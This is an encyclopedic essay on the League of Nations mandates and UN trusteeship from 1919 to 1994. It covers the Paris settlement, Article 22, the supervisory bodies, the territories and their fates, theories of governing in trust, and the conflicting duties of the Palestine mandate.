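# League of Nations mandates and UN trusteeship: the "sacred trust of civilization"

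## The two systems in outline, 1919 to 1994

Between 1919 and 1994, several states governed territories under an international duty to rule them for the good of their inhabitants. The League of Nations, the association of states founded after the First World War, called such a territory a mandate and the state that governed it the mandatory. The United Nations, which replaced the League after the Second World War, called it a trust territory and the governing state the administering authority. Article 22 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, gave the duty its lasting name, a "sacred trust of civilization". Every mandate had been a German colony or part of the Ottoman Empire, and most later became trust territories.

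The idea of a trust was older than the League, but outside supervision was new in 1919. At Berlin in 1885 the powers dividing up Africa promised to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes", and in 1900 the American president called the Philippines an "unsought trust". But the League of Nations' *The Mandates System* (1945) points out that no higher authority existed to hear a claim that a power had broken the Berlin promises, and that nobody had thought of setting up a permanent body to check on them.

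### The bargain at Paris

When the First World War ended, Allied armies held the German colonies and the Arab lands of the Ottoman Empire. Some of the occupiers meant to keep these territories. This conflicted with the Russian revolutionaries' 1917 call for a peace without annexations, and with the fifth of President Woodrow Wilson's Fourteen Points, which required that the interests of colonial populations have "equal weight" with the claims of governments.

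In a pamphlet of December 1918, *The League of Nations: A Practical Suggestion*, Jan Smuts, a South African general and member of Britain's war cabinet, argued that the League should inherit the lands of the fallen empires in Eastern Europe and the Near East. No victor should annex them. Where a people needed outside help to run its affairs, the League should name one experienced state to govern on its behalf under a written charter. Smuts opposed sending the League's own officials because, he argued, joint administration by several nations had failed wherever powers had tried it on a population, resulting in "paralysis tempered by intrigue". The League should keep ultimate control and hear appeals from the territory against any gross breach of the charter. The governing state, called the mandatory, would keep trade open to all nations and raise no army beyond what policing required.

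Smuts left the German colonies out of his mandate plan. He wrote that their inhabitants were "barbarians" to whom no one could practicably apply self-determination, the right of a people to decide its own political status. A London telegram of 12 January 1919, in *The League of Nations* on Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers, gave his main principle as no annexations "apart from Alsace-Lorraine and the German colonies". South Africa had conquered one of those colonies, German South West Africa, in 1915, and Smuts wanted to annex it rather than hold it under a mandate. Getz's *Smuts and the Politics of Colonial Expansion* assigns him a central part in both the conquest and the annexation campaign of 1918 and 1919.

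Wilson liked the plan, wrote it into his first two drafts of the Covenant in January 1919, and extended it to the German colonies. This put him in conflict with the Dominions, the self-governing countries of the British Empire. Australia claimed New Guinea, New Zealand claimed Samoa and South Africa claimed South West Africa. According to the Evening Post's *Paris Council* (1919), Wilson insisted that Americans would resent anything "savouring of land-grabbing", while David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, insisted that the British public wanted the Dominions satisfied. Japan complicated the dispute because it wanted the German islands north of the equator. Another dispatch that month, Papers Past's *Retention of Samoa*, presented League administration of the Pacific islands as a way to calm American fears of Japanese expansion without openly discriminating against Japan.

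The compromise came on 30 January, in the Council of Ten, where the five main victors met. The secretary's notes of the meeting survive as the Office of the Historian's *Paris Peace Conf. 180.03101/24* (1919), published by the historians of the US State Department. Lloyd George proposed to accept mandates for all the conquered territories but to sort them into three classes:

- lands such as Arabia, with a civilized but unorganized population, where "a century might elapse" before proper organization;
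- distant tropical colonies, where the full mandate principle would apply, including trade open to all nations;
- lands that almost formed part of a neighbouring power's own organization, in which case that neighbour would have to be the mandatory.

Class C mandates gave the Dominions much of what annexation would have given them. Lloyd George offered New Guinea as an example of Class B, but Australia eventually received it on the looser Class C terms.

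Wilson called the paper gratifying but objected that nobody could tell Australia what a mandate would involve, since the League had no constitution yet. He also said that handing a people over in perpetuity, with no voice in its future, would go against the principles of the conference. Lloyd George replied that this filled him with despair. He wanted a settlement, as the British Empire was keeping 1,084,000 troops in the Turkish Empire alone. Wilson accepted the paper provisionally. William Hughes of Australia withheld his assent until his colleagues at home had met, Baron Makino accepted subject to instructions from Tokyo, and Vittorio Orlando of Italy asked for his country's share of any mandates. The resolution passed into the Covenant with modest changes, including the addition of an expert commission.

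Germany gave up its colonies to the "Principal Allied and Associated Powers", and the Supreme Council of those powers, not the League, chose the mandatories. Hughes had argued on 30 January that the men in the room were already the League in fact and should decide who got what, and they did. By early February a press report, Papers Past's *International Control*, called it "safe to assume" that New Zealand would get Samoa, South Africa South West Africa, and Japan the northern islands. The formal decision followed on 7 May 1919. The Office of the Historian's *Paris Peace Conf. 180.03401/149* lists Wilson, Clemenceau, Lloyd George and Orlando at the table with a few ministers and aides, and nobody from the territories. The League came into existence in January 1920, but it also had no part in the Supreme Council's distribution of the Ottoman lands at San Remo that April.

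### Article 22 in plain words

The text, which stands in full in the United Nations' *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations*, has nine paragraphs.

1. Some territories have lost their former rulers through the war, and their peoples are "not yet able to stand by themselves" in the modern world. The well-being and development of these peoples form a sacred trust of civilization, and the Covenant must contain securities for its performance.
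2. The best method is to entrust their "tutelage" (guardianship, as over a minor) to advanced nations that have the resources, experience or location for it and are willing. These nations act as mandatories on behalf of the League.
3. The terms must vary with the people's stage of development, the territory's location, its economy and similar circumstances.
4. Certain communities of the former Turkish Empire can have provisional recognition as independent nations, with a mandatory to advise and assist them until they can stand alone. Their wishes must be a principal consideration in choosing the mandatory.
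5. Other peoples, especially in Central Africa, need a mandatory that administers the territory itself. It must guarantee freedom of conscience and religion, prohibit abuses such as the slave, arms and liquor trades, build no military bases, train the inhabitants only for police work and local defence, and give other League members equal opportunities for trade.
6. South West Africa and certain South Pacific islands are so thinly peopled, small, remote or close to the mandatory that it can best govern them under its own laws as "integral portions of its territory". The safeguards for the indigenous population still apply.
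7. Every mandatory must send the League Council an annual report.
8. Where League members have not already agreed how much authority a mandatory has, the Council must define it.
9. A permanent commission must examine the reports and advise the Council.

Paragraphs 4, 5 and 6 of Article 22 describe what soon became known as the Class A, B and C mandates, ranked by supposed readiness for self-rule. The letters came from a committee of colonial experts that met in London under Lord Milner in July 1919, not from the Article itself. The Article also omits the right of appeal from the territory that Smuts had proposed. It mentions the inhabitants' wishes only in paragraph 4, as a factor in choosing the mandatory, and the Supreme Council then made that choice.

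A separate document, also called a mandate, set the detailed terms for each territory. The Council confirmed the C mandates in December 1920. The others took longer, chiefly because the United States, which never joined the League, asked to see the drafts first. The B mandates came into force in July 1922, and those for Syria and Lebanon and for Palestine in September 1923. Iraq never had such a document. Britain made a treaty with the Iraqi king instead, and in 1924 the Council accepted the arrangement as giving effect to Article 22.

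### Who answered to whom

A mandatory answered to the League Council, the smaller body in which the leading powers sat with a few other states. The Permanent Mandates Commission, which first met in October 1921, did the preparatory work. It had nine members at first and ten from 1927, most of them from countries that held no mandate. It questioned each mandatory's representative on the annual report and sent its observations to the Council. According to the League of Nations history, the Commission could neither bind a mandatory nor address recommendations to it directly. The Assembly, in which all League members sat, could debate mandates and pass resolutions, but the Council made the decisions.

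The mandates required the mandatory to submit to the Permanent Court of International Justice at The Hague any dispute with another League member over a mandate's interpretation or application, if negotiation failed. Inhabitants could not take a dispute to the Court, but they could petition the Commission, though only through the government they were complaining about.

### From the League to the United Nations

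The UN Charter of 1945 devotes three chapters to dependent peoples. Chapter XII (Articles 75 to 85) creates the trusteeship system. Chapter XIII (Articles 86 to 91) creates the Trusteeship Council, which supervised that system. Chapter XI (Articles 73 and 74) covers all other colonies.

The United Nations' *International Trusteeship System* lists three sources of territories for the system under Chapter XII of the Charter: existing mandates, lands detached from enemy states in the Second World War, and any territory that a state chose to put in. Each territory entered only through its own agreement with the state that was to administer it, and no state ever volunteered a colony. The Charter set a more definite goal than Article 22 had, "self-government or independence". The Trusteeship Council examined reports and petitions, as the Mandates Commission had, and could also send visiting missions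 to inspect a territory, which the Commission had not done. The Security Council supervised any "strategic area", a territory or part of one set apart for its military importance.

Chapter XI placed much weaker duties on colonial powers. Article 73 also uses the phrase "sacred trust" and calls the inhabitants' interests paramount, but it commits the colonial power only to developing self-government and does not mention independence. The power had to send the UN Secretary-General statistical and technical information on economic, social and educational conditions. It did not have to report on political conditions, and the Article sets up no council to question the reports. These duties applied to most of the colonial world. The United Nations' *Decolonization brochure* counts 72 non-self-governing territories at the UN's founding, against 11 trust territories. According to New World Encyclopedia's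 *United Nations Trusteeship Council*, some had wanted the Trusteeship Council to oversee all the non-self-governing territories, but the great powers found that too radical.

The League Assembly passed its *Resolution on Mandates* (1946) on 18 April 1946, unanimously with Egypt abstaining. The Assembly praised the Commission's work and recognized that the League's functions over the mandates would end with the League. It noted that the three Charter chapters embodied corresponding principles, and that the remaining mandatories intended to keep governing under the terms of their mandates "until other arrangements have been agreed" with the United Nations. The resolution contains no clause transferring the League's supervision to the UN. It also sets no date by which a mandatory had to agree to other arrangements, and South Africa never did.

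### The territories

| Territory | Governing state | Class of mandate | Trust territory? | End of the mandate or trusteeship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Britain | A | No | 1932: independent on joining the League |
| Syria and Lebanon | France | A | No | By 1946: independent as two states, both UN members from 1945 |
| Palestine | Britain | A | No | 1948: Britain gave up the mandate; Israel declared its independence and war followed |
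| Transjordan (under the Palestine mandate) | Britain | A | No | 1946: independent, later Jordan |
| Tanganyika | Britain | B | Yes | 1961: independent, now part of Tanzania |
| Ruanda-Urundi | Belgium | B | Yes | 1962: independent as Rwanda and Burundi |
| Cameroons (British) | Britain | B | Yes | 1961: after a plebiscite the north joined Nigeria and the south joined Cameroon |
| Cameroons (French) | France | B | Yes | 1960: independent as Cameroon |
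| Togoland (British) | Britain | B | Yes | 1957: united with the Gold Coast to form Ghana |
| Togoland (French) | France | B | Yes | 1960: independent as Togo |
| **South West Africa** | South Africa | C | **No: the only B or C mandate that never became one** | 1990: independent as Namibia, after a long dispute over the mandate |
| New Guinea | Australia | C | Yes | 1975: independent with Papua as Papua New Guinea |
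| Nauru | Australia, with Britain and New Zealand | C | Yes | 1968: independent |
| Western Samoa | New Zealand | C | Yes | 1962: independent, now Samoa |
| Pacific islands north of the equator | Japan, then the United States | C | Yes, as a strategic area | 1986: Northern Mariana Islands became a US commonwealth, Marshall Islands and Micronesia states in free association with the US; 1994: Palau followed as a state in free association |
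| **Somaliland** | Italy | **None: never a mandate** | Yes | 1960: united with British Somaliland to form Somalia |

Italy received no mandate, though its prime minister had asked for a share in January 1919. The only territory it administered under either system was Somaliland, a former colony it had lost in the Second World War.

Palau was the last trust territory. With no territories left to supervise, the Trusteeship Council suspended operations on 1 November 1994. The United Nations says that all 11 territories became independent or voluntarily joined independent neighbours. That is accurate except for the Northern Mariana Islands, which came under the sovereignty of the state that had been administering them.

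## What it means to govern a people in trust

A state that governs another people in trust claims a power that it does not own and must use for someone else's good. A political trust of this kind has six parts:

- a trustee, who holds the power to govern;
- a beneficiary, the people for whose good the trustee must use it;
- a purpose, the good that the trustee is supposed to bring about;
- terms, which limit what the trustee may do;
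- a supervisor, to whom the trustee must account;
- an end, the date or event at which the trustee gives up the power.

Governing a people in trust requires a supervisor who can check whether the ruler is keeping its promise, and an intended end to the ruler's control, without which trusteeship is hard to tell apart from ownership.

Most of the six elements of a trust are easy to find in the mandates system. The inhabitants were the beneficiary, their "well-being and development" was the purpose, the separate mandate documents set the terms, and the League Council supervised. It is less clear who the trustee was. Leonard Woolf, a British writer and former colonial official in Ceylon, treated the League as the trustee in *Mandates and Empire* (1920) and the mandatory as "merely an agent of the League with limited powers". The League of Nations history of 1945 instead compared the mandatory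 to a guardian in civil law, who must be entirely disinterested and take no profit from the ward. The choice matters if the mandatory misbehaves, because a principal can normally dismiss an agent, whereas a guardian usually stays until a court removes him. Article 22's phrase "not yet able to stand by themselves" implies that the trust would end, but the article sets no date or test for ending it.

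### Trusts, mandates and their legal relatives

The drafters took their vocabulary from private law. "Trust" is a term of English law, "mandate" comes from the Roman contract of *mandatum*, and "tutelage" comes from the law of guardianship. Governing in trust is also related to forms of rule that governments already used abroad.

| Legal form | How it works | Present in Article 22 | Absent from Article 22 |
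|---|---|---|---|
| Private-law trust | A trustee holds property for a beneficiary, who can sue if the trustee misuses it | The duty to act for someone else's good | The beneficiary's right to sue |
| Roman *mandatum* | An agent performs a task without pay for the principal who appointed him, and answers to that principal | Mandatories act "on behalf of the League" and report to its Council | Any role for the inhabitants as principal; an express power to dismiss the agent |
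| Guardianship of a minor | An adult manages a child's affairs until the child reaches a fixed age | "Tutelage" of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" | A fixed age, or any other date |
| Protectorate | A local ruler keeps some internal authority and by treaty leaves foreign relations to a stronger state | Class A: provisional independence, with a mandatory to advise and assist | The treaty with a local ruler |
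| Colony | A state governs the territory as its own and answers to no outside body | Class C: rule under the mandatory's own laws | The freedom from outside conditions and reports |
| Military occupation | An army governs enemy territory until a settlement decides its future, and must generally leave existing laws in place | Temporary rule that does not depend on the inhabitants' consent | The duty to leave things largely as they are: a mandatory had to develop the territory |

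In private law, trusts, agency and guardianship all give the person whose affairs are being managed some protection that the power-holder does not control. The beneficiary can go to court, the principal can dismiss the agent, and the child will grow up whatever the guardian does. People under a mandate could petition the League, but they had none of these protections. English lawyers use the term "trust in the higher sense" for a governmental duty that courts will not enforce like a private trust. Defenders of the mandates could reply that no international court in 1919 would have heard a people without a state, so a supervisor had to act in the inhabitants' place. The inhabitants' protection then depended on the quality of that supervisor.

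### Burke and the East India Company

The best-known early argument for political trusteeship concerned the East India Company, a British trading corporation. By 1783 the Company had an army of sixty thousand and, by the politician Edmund Burke's estimate, ruled some thirty million people in India. Charles James Fox brought a bill to the House of Commons that would have given control of the Company to commissioners named by Parliament. The Company's supporters objected that the bill attacked its chartered rights.

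Burke accepted that the charter was valid but argued that it did not settle the matter. In the central passage, which Allsobrook and Boisen quote in *Illusions of Sovereignty with Postcolonial Governmentality*, he argued that people are naturally equal, so any political power that some hold over others is artificial and takes something away from that equality. Nobody can therefore hold such power merely for private benefit. It is "in the strictest sense a trust", and every trust must be accountable. Burke added that a trust ends altogether when the trustee departs substantially from its purpose, but he would remove the Company only if the matter was important and the abuse was great, habitual and incurable under the existing management.

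Burke considered the Company accountable to Parliament, which had granted its charter, and not to the Indians it governed. The trust he described also had no end date, because he wanted Britain to rule India well, not to leave. The House of Lords rejected the bill that December.

The word "trustee" later took on a different meaning in South Africa. In 1895 Jan Smuts told an audience at Kimberley that the white race must be "trustees for the coloured races". Allsobrook and Boisen argue that Burke's trustee was directly responsible for securing his subjects' rights, while Smuts's version left each people to develop separately under its own customs and passed much of the responsibility to local authorities. They see Smuts's version as a later justification for apartheid and its "homelands".

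### The Berlin Act and the Congo Free State

In the century between Burke and the partition of Africa, the campaign against slavery gave trusteeship another motive. The political theorist William Bain traces this history in *Between Anarchy and Society*. According to a review of the book by Lang (2004), Bain found that many Britons wanted to atone for their country's part in the slave trade.

The fourteen states that met at Berlin in 1884 and 1885, none of them from sub-Saharan Africa, wrote a duty of this kind into a treaty. Article 6 of the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa* (1885) bound every power with sovereign rights or influence in the Congo basin to care for the inhabitants' "moral and material well-being" and to help suppress slavery. Article 5 prohibited trade monopolies. Only Article 8 provided for supervision, which it assigned to an international commission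 for navigation on the Congo, and only in places where no power exercised sovereignty or a protectorate. Elsewhere, governments in dispute could agree to ask the commission for its good offices. Anyone wronged by one of the commission's agents could complain through his country's consul, but this was of little use to an African villager.

From 1885, King Leopold II of Belgium ruled most of the basin as the Congo Free State, his personal possession, and presented his rule as a humanitarian undertaking. But his officials and the companies he favoured forced villagers to collect rubber and ivory by taking hostages and killing or mutilating people. According to Woolf, the rulers parcelled out the land among European companies and declared by law that its produce belonged to them. Historians dispute the number of deaths, and many estimates run into the millions.

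Lang recounts that Britain protested by appealing to the Berlin agreement and a later one made at Brussels, but neither gave anyone the power to remove Leopold. Public exposure had more effect. The British consul Roger Casement reported on the abuses in 1904, the journalist E. D. Morel led a campaign against them, and in 1908 Belgium took the Congo from its king and made it a colony. Leopold's trust had a trustee, a beneficiary, a purpose and some terms, but no supervisor with authority over him and no planned end. The remedy was to hand the territory to another colonial ruler.

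The Congo shows that a ruler can claim to govern in trust and then betray that trust, but not that every trust must fail. The general case for trusteeship requires all four of these premises: some peoples cannot yet govern themselves, outsiders can govern them for their good, supervision will make the outsiders do so, and the arrangement is temporary.

### Some peoples cannot yet govern themselves

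Many officials in 1919 took this premise to be a fact about race. Woolf argued more carefully that Europeans had broken up African systems of government and imposed an economy of private land, wages and companies on communal farming societies. The African, he wrote, was "no match for that system" because he lacked the knowledge to understand it. Woolf believed that Africans everywhere were already capable of local self-government, and he expected education to prepare them for the rest. On this view, the incapacity was partial and curable, and conquest had caused much of it.

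Antony Anghie's *The Evolution of International Law* (2006) argues that international law itself produced the incapacity attributed to non-European peoples. The Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria, writing in the sixteenth century, granted that the peoples of the Americas had reason, laws and magistrates. He then suggested that they fell short of what a lawful state required and that Spain should govern them as a trustee. In 1894 John Westlake, a professor of international law at Cambridge, tested whether a people was civilized by whether it provided a government under which Europeans could live the complex life they were used to at home. A society that governed itself well but had made no provision for foreign settlers and traders would fail this test.

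Jurists denied sovereignty to societies they considered uncivilized, which left those societies with no legal means of objecting to conquest. Yet the same jurists accepted that local chiefs had enough authority to sign away their lands by treaty. International lawyers then presented European rule as the way for these societies to become civilized and, eventually, sovereign.

A defender can accept most of this history. A people that has lost its institutions may need protection from companies and settlers, whoever destroyed those institutions. That was roughly Woolf's position, and it is a good argument for keeping the companies out but a weaker one for putting a colonial power in charge. Anghie's evidence is also limited, since it is largely what jurists wrote. It shows that Westlake's test measured usefulness to Europeans, but not that every territory in 1919 could have run a modern state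 unaided.

### Others can govern them for their good

Woolf had some evidence for this. In a few British possessions in West Africa, the government treated the land as African property and refused to sell it to Europeans. Exports there ranged from 10 shillings to £4 or £5 per head. In British East Africa, where white settlers employed Africans, often under compulsion, the figure was less than 2 shillings. Woolf conceded that West Africa was much more fertile, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the policy contributed. But it undercuts the settlers' claim that Africans could not make economic use of their own land, and it suggests that a foreign government could choose to protect them.

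Woolf wrote that outside those West African territories the colonial powers had sacrificed their African subjects' interests to settlers and companies. The government of British East Africa raised more than £325,000 a year, mainly from Africans, and spent £1,200 of it, less than 0.4 percent, on education for nearly three million people.

In "The African Roots of War" (1915), the African American scholar W. E. B. Du Bois argued that colonial profits no longer went only to merchants and employers. White workers also received a share, he wrote, which gave democratic nations a common interest in exploitation. If so, making the trustee more democratic at home does little for a beneficiary who has no vote there. Du Bois still supported some outside help. The Pan-African Congress that he organized in Paris in February 1919 asked for international protection of Africans and for a part in their own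 government that would grow as they developed. In 1921 he went to Geneva with a request that the League appoint a person of African descent to the Mandates Commission, but the League never did.

Bain's objection to trusteeship would apply even to a generous and competent trustee. His thesis, *The idea of trusteeship in international society*, describes trusteeship as a relation of "virtue, inequality, and tutelage", in which those judged fit rule in the interest of those judged incapable. His article *In praise of folly* contrasts trust with contract and argues that the relationship between trustee and beneficiary is coercive and rules out consent. The closing lines of his book, which Lang quotes, call trusteeship "imperial by nature". Bain holds that people deserve respect because they are human, whether or not respecting them produces order or wealth, so more schools and better hospitals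 would not answer his objection. He extends the objection to the UN administrations of the 1990s, as the lawyer Ralph Wilde later did in his own terms.

The traditional reply is that appointing a guardian for a child is no insult. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), extended this reasoning to whole societies he considered to be in their infancy. But the inhabitants of the mandates included adults who had run farms, courts and kingdoms, and the victors classified them by territory without examining anyone's abilities. A better defense is that most of these territories would probably have been annexed in 1919 otherwise, which would have shown their people even less respect. That is a good reason to prefer a mandate to a colony, but not to independence.

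### Supervision will make them do so

The Congo is the best argument for supervising colonial powers. In *From Colonizers to Guardians*, Forji Amin (2026) observes that the Berlin powers left enforcement mainly to the colonizers, whereas the League Covenant added outside checks. Forji Amin nevertheless concludes that in practice the mandates prolonged colonial exploitation.

Woolf wrote that the mandate system would be "a sham" without constant control by the League. For supervision to be real, he argued, the League would have to write each territory's constitution and revise it periodically as self-government grew. Its Commission would need full powers to inspect the territory and inquire into complaints. If a mandatory still failed in its duties, the League would have to be able to change or revoke the mandate, with the Permanent Court settling any dispute between the League and the mandatory.

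The League acquired only part of this. The Council had to consent to any change in a mandate's terms. But the Commission did not inspect the territories, no mandate contained a clause allowing the League to revoke it, and the Court could not hear a dispute between a mandatory and the League. Woolf noticed in 1920 that the Allies' Supreme Council seemed to be taking over the League's powers. Burke's Parliament could in principle have taken India from the Company, but the League had no comparable power over Britain or France, which both held mandates and had permanent seats on its Council.

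Defenders put their hopes in publicity instead. They argued that a government that must explain itself every year to foreign experts will behave better than one that answers only to itself. This is plausible, and the campaign against Leopold gives it some support, but shame works slowly, and only if outsiders learn what has happened.

### The arrangement is temporary

The League's 1945 history inferred from the idea of tutelage that a mandate was not, in principle, meant to last indefinitely. In Woolf's account of how a mandate might end, Africans would start with local self-government, take over more of the administration as education spread, and eventually control the central government too.

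Anghie (2016), in *International Institutions and the Colonial Origins of Law and Development*, points out that the Covenant made sovereign statehood an explicit goal only for the Middle Eastern mandates. For Africa and the Pacific, interpreters settled on "self-government", a broad term that could imply statehood but did not guarantee it. The mandatory power also had a conflict of interest. It ran the schools and courts that were supposed to prepare the inhabitants to govern themselves, it supplied most of the evidence about their progress, and it would lose the territory if they were ready.

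Defenders can answer that a trustee that leaves on a fixed date may leave power to whoever has the most guns. They can also point out that almost every territory became independent or joined an independent state, but so did most colonies, often in the same years. British Togoland, a trust territory, and the neighboring colony of the Gold Coast left British rule on the same day in 1957 as a single country, Ghana. The dates alone therefore cannot show that the trust ended foreign rule any sooner.

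## For whose benefit: inhabitants, settlers and the outside world

The mandates had several beneficiaries, which made it harder for a trustee to know whom to serve. Article 22 of the Covenant named the well-being of the inhabitants first, but it also promised League members equal trading opportunities in Central Africa. The Palestine mandate added a duty to the Jewish people, most of whom lived elsewhere. The Covenant did not rank these claims or provide a procedure for deciding between them.

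### Lugard's dual mandate

Frederick Lugard, a former governor-general of Nigeria who later joined the Permanent Mandates Commission, argued in a 1922 book that a power governing tropical Africa has a "dual mandate" as trustee both for the advancement of the inhabitants and for the rest of the world, which needs what the tropics produce. According to The Spectator's review, *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa* (1922), he reasoned that tropical products are necessary to everyone and are therefore in a sense the property of humanity, so administrators must develop them but may not take Africans' personal property.

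Lugard argued that Europe's growing industrial population could no longer feed itself or supply its own factories. Africa had what Europe lacked, he wrote, including millions of tons of oil nuts rotting in the forests. He concluded that no ruling power may keep these resources for itself and that the inhabitants have no right to withhold them. He expected the duties to the outside world and to the inhabitants to support each other, since trade paid for railways and gave African growers a market. He added that this required the ruler to seek no advantage of its own and to have interests that coincided with those of the inhabitants.

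The interests of the inhabitants and of outsiders did not always coincide. Britain put a duty on palm kernels exported from West Africa to places outside the Empire, which helped British mills and narrowed the African growers' market. Lugard treated such duties as temporary war measures. He conceded that a restriction imposed without the dependency's consent, and not for its benefit, would be contrary to trusteeship. But he also asked whether Africans should help pay for the war and for future defence, after the government had consulted "the more intelligent chiefs". The government would have chosen whom to consult and then decided how much Africans owed. Under Lugard's theory, Africans had a claim to good government but no way to refuse development they did not want.

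### Equal trade for League members

The Class B mandates gave legal force to some of the outside world's claims. According to the League of Nations history, the mandatory had to give nationals of every League member the same rights as its own nationals to enter the territory, acquire property and trade there. It had to grant concessions for natural resources without regard to nationality, and it could not create a monopoly that benefited itself or its citizens. Essential public works were exempt.

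Inhabitants could gain from the rule that all League members be treated equally in trade. More buyers might mean better prices for their crops, and the ban on monopolies addressed one of the abuses of Leopold's Congo. But the rule also prevented a territory's government from offering one member lower duties in return for better access to that member's market. It protected foreign traders whether or not equal treatment suited the territory.

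The Class C mandates had no equal-trade clause. Paragraph 6 of Article 22 carried over only the safeguards "in the interests of the indigenous population", and the mandatories did not count equal trade among these, so they could favour their own citizens. On Nauru, the three governing states kept the phosphate for themselves. When the Council confirmed the Class C mandates in December 1920, Japan put on record that it did not accept discrimination against Japanese subjects.

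Foreign businessmen also had a better route to a remedy than the inhabitants. Mavrommatis, a Greek citizen, held Ottoman concessions for public works in Jerusalem, and the British administration granted overlapping rights to Pinhas Rutenberg, a Zionist engineer. Greece took Britain to the Permanent Court under the Palestine mandate. In 1925 the Court found that Britain had breached its obligations for a time, but awarded no damages because Mavrommatis had proved no loss. An Arab farmer in Palestine with a grievance about land had no state that could bring his case.

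### Two promises in one mandate

In November 1917 Arthur Balfour, the British foreign secretary, declared that his government favoured a national home for the Jewish people in Palestine. The mandate repeated this Balfour Declaration and added duties to carry it out. The Center for Israel Education reproduces the text, which also includes protections for everyone else.

| Part of the mandate | Duty towards the Jewish national home | Duty towards the existing population |
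|---|---|---|
| Preamble | To put into effect the declaration in favour of "a National Home for the Jewish people" | To do nothing that might "prejudice the civil and religious rights of existing non-Jewish communities" |
| Article 2 | To create conditions that "will secure the establishment of the Jewish National Home" | To develop self-governing institutions and safeguard "the civil and religious rights of all the inhabitants" |
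| Article 4 | To recognize a Jewish agency that advises and cooperates with the administration | No equivalent body |
| Article 6 | To "facilitate Jewish immigration under suitable conditions" and encourage "close settlement by Jews on the land" | To ensure that "the rights and position of other sections of the population" are not prejudiced |

Arabs were the large majority in Palestine, yet the word "Arab" does not appear in the mandate's articles. The only related word is "Arabic", listed as an official language. The mandate also did not define "national home" or state whether "civil and religious rights" included political ones.

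The population changed quickly under these terms. The League of Nations history counts about 84,000 Jews among 752,000 people in 1922, or 11 percent. At the end of 1938 it estimates 411,000 Jews among 1,435,000 people, or 29 percent. The Muslim population had also grown by more than 300,000, almost entirely because births exceeded deaths. Arabs were still the majority, but they could see that continued immigration might end their majority.

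### What each side thought the trust required

Arab leaders read Article 22 as making the territory's inhabitants the sole beneficiaries of a mandate. The article provisionally recognized former Ottoman communities as independent, which supported their case. According to the Center for Israel Education, the Arabs of Palestine had preferred the United States to Britain as mandatory. In February 1922, a delegation of Palestinian Muslims and Christians wrote to the Colonial Office that only a national government, responsible to a parliament elected by Muslims, Christians and Jews, could protect Arab interests. Under the Arab leaders' interpretation, a mandatory that admitted settlers against the majority's will was breaking the trust, even if a later document required it to admit them.

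The Colonial Office replied the following month that it did not consider the people of Palestine less advanced than those of Iraq and Syria. But it said that Britain had made its pledge to the Jews before the Covenant existed, and would not allow a constitution that might prevent it from keeping that pledge. Britain was therefore withholding self-government from one beneficiary of the mandate to protect its promise to another, rather than on the usual ground that the people were not ready to govern themselves.

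Zionists read the mandate as a promise to Jews everywhere, including those who had not yet come. The Jewish Agency for Palestine's *The Jewish Case Against the Palestine White Paper* (1939) argued that successive British governments had accepted the obligations of the Balfour Declaration as "a solemn trust". It quoted Smuts, who in 1930 had called the declaration the foundation of a great policy of international justice. The national home was meant to give Jews one country where they would not depend on a majority's tolerance, and a policy that let the Arab majority stop immigration would defeat that purpose. By 1939 the Zionist case was also about rescue, since Jews were trying to escape Germany and few countries would take them.

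British governments held that they owed both duties and could perform them. Until 1936 they generally admitted as many immigrants as they judged the economy could absorb. Then an Arab revolt broke out, and in May 1939 Britain changed its policy in a White Paper. It allowed another 75,000 Jewish immigrants over five years, after which any further immigration would require Arab consent. It also restricted land sales and planned an independent state in which Arabs and Jews would share authority.

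In June, Malcolm MacDonald, the colonial secretary, defended this policy before the Mandates Commission (League of Nations, *Minutes of the Thirty-Sixth Session*, 1939). He argued that the national home now existed and that Britain had to attend to its other obligation. He said the Arabs' "rights and position" must include normal political rights, or they would be the only people under mandate without them. Those rights, he argued, included a say over immigration that threatened to make them inferior in their own country. He noted that Arab representatives had also rejected the proposals, because the proposals did not give the Arab majority control.

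### The Commission's attempts to reconcile the duties

The Commission first directly faced the conflict after riots in August 1929 killed about 250 Jews and Arabs. It held a special session from 3 to 21 June 1930, according to the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Seventeenth (Extraordinary) Session* (1930). It endorsed the British view that the obligations to the two sections of the population were "of equal weight". This ruled out ignoring either group but did not help officials decide how many immigration permits to issue.

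In 1937 a British Royal Commission under Lord Peel concluded that the Palestine mandate could not work and proposed dividing the country. According to the League of Nations' *Mandate for Palestine*, the minutes of a second special session, the British representative told the Permanent Mandates Commission that his government generally agreed with Peel's conclusions. The Mandates Commission supported further study of partition but opposed immediate independence for the two new states, which it thought would first need a period of supervision. It also remarked that the mandate had become almost unworkable once a Royal Commission had publicly declared it so. Britain dropped partition in 1938 after another inquiry failed to find workable borders.

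The members questioned MacDonald closely in 1939. William Rappard of Switzerland pointed out that a free people's political rights must include the right to object to another people's national home within its borders. If the mandate protected those rights in full, it would contradict itself. He therefore read "civil and religious rights" more narrowly, as protecting property, person and community life. MacDonald relied on a message that Commander Hogarth had carried to King Hussein of the Hejaz, an Arab ally, in January 1918. The message promised that Jewish settlement would go only as far as was compatible with the existing population's economic and political freedom.

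The Commission's chairman answered that the League had known nothing of this message when it conferred the mandate. Frederik van Asbeck of the Netherlands thought the message, as MacDonald read it, undermined the Balfour Declaration. He considered the national home the main obligation and the protection of the other communities subordinate to it. MacDonald replied by quoting the Commission's own finding of 1930. Van Asbeck said he had already disagreed with that finding in 1937.

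Rappard's objection to MacDonald's reading is hard to answer. But MacDonald was right that Rappard's narrower reading left most of the inhabitants of a Class A mandate without a say in the largest question about their country's future. The mandate's wording allowed supporters of either reading to claim they were following the text.

*Palestine Mandate*, a 1939 newspaper dispatch, reports that the Commission found that the White Paper did not follow the Commission's own long-held interpretation of the mandate, but admitted that other interpretations might be possible. *League Body Majority Holds White Paper Violates Mandate Partition Urged as Solution*, a report by the Jewish news agency JTA, lists the Belgian, Swiss, Norwegian and Dutch members as unable to say that the policy conformed to the mandate. The British, French and Portuguese members thought that circumstances justified the policy,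 provided the Council did not object. War began in September, before the Council had ruled, and Britain applied the policy.

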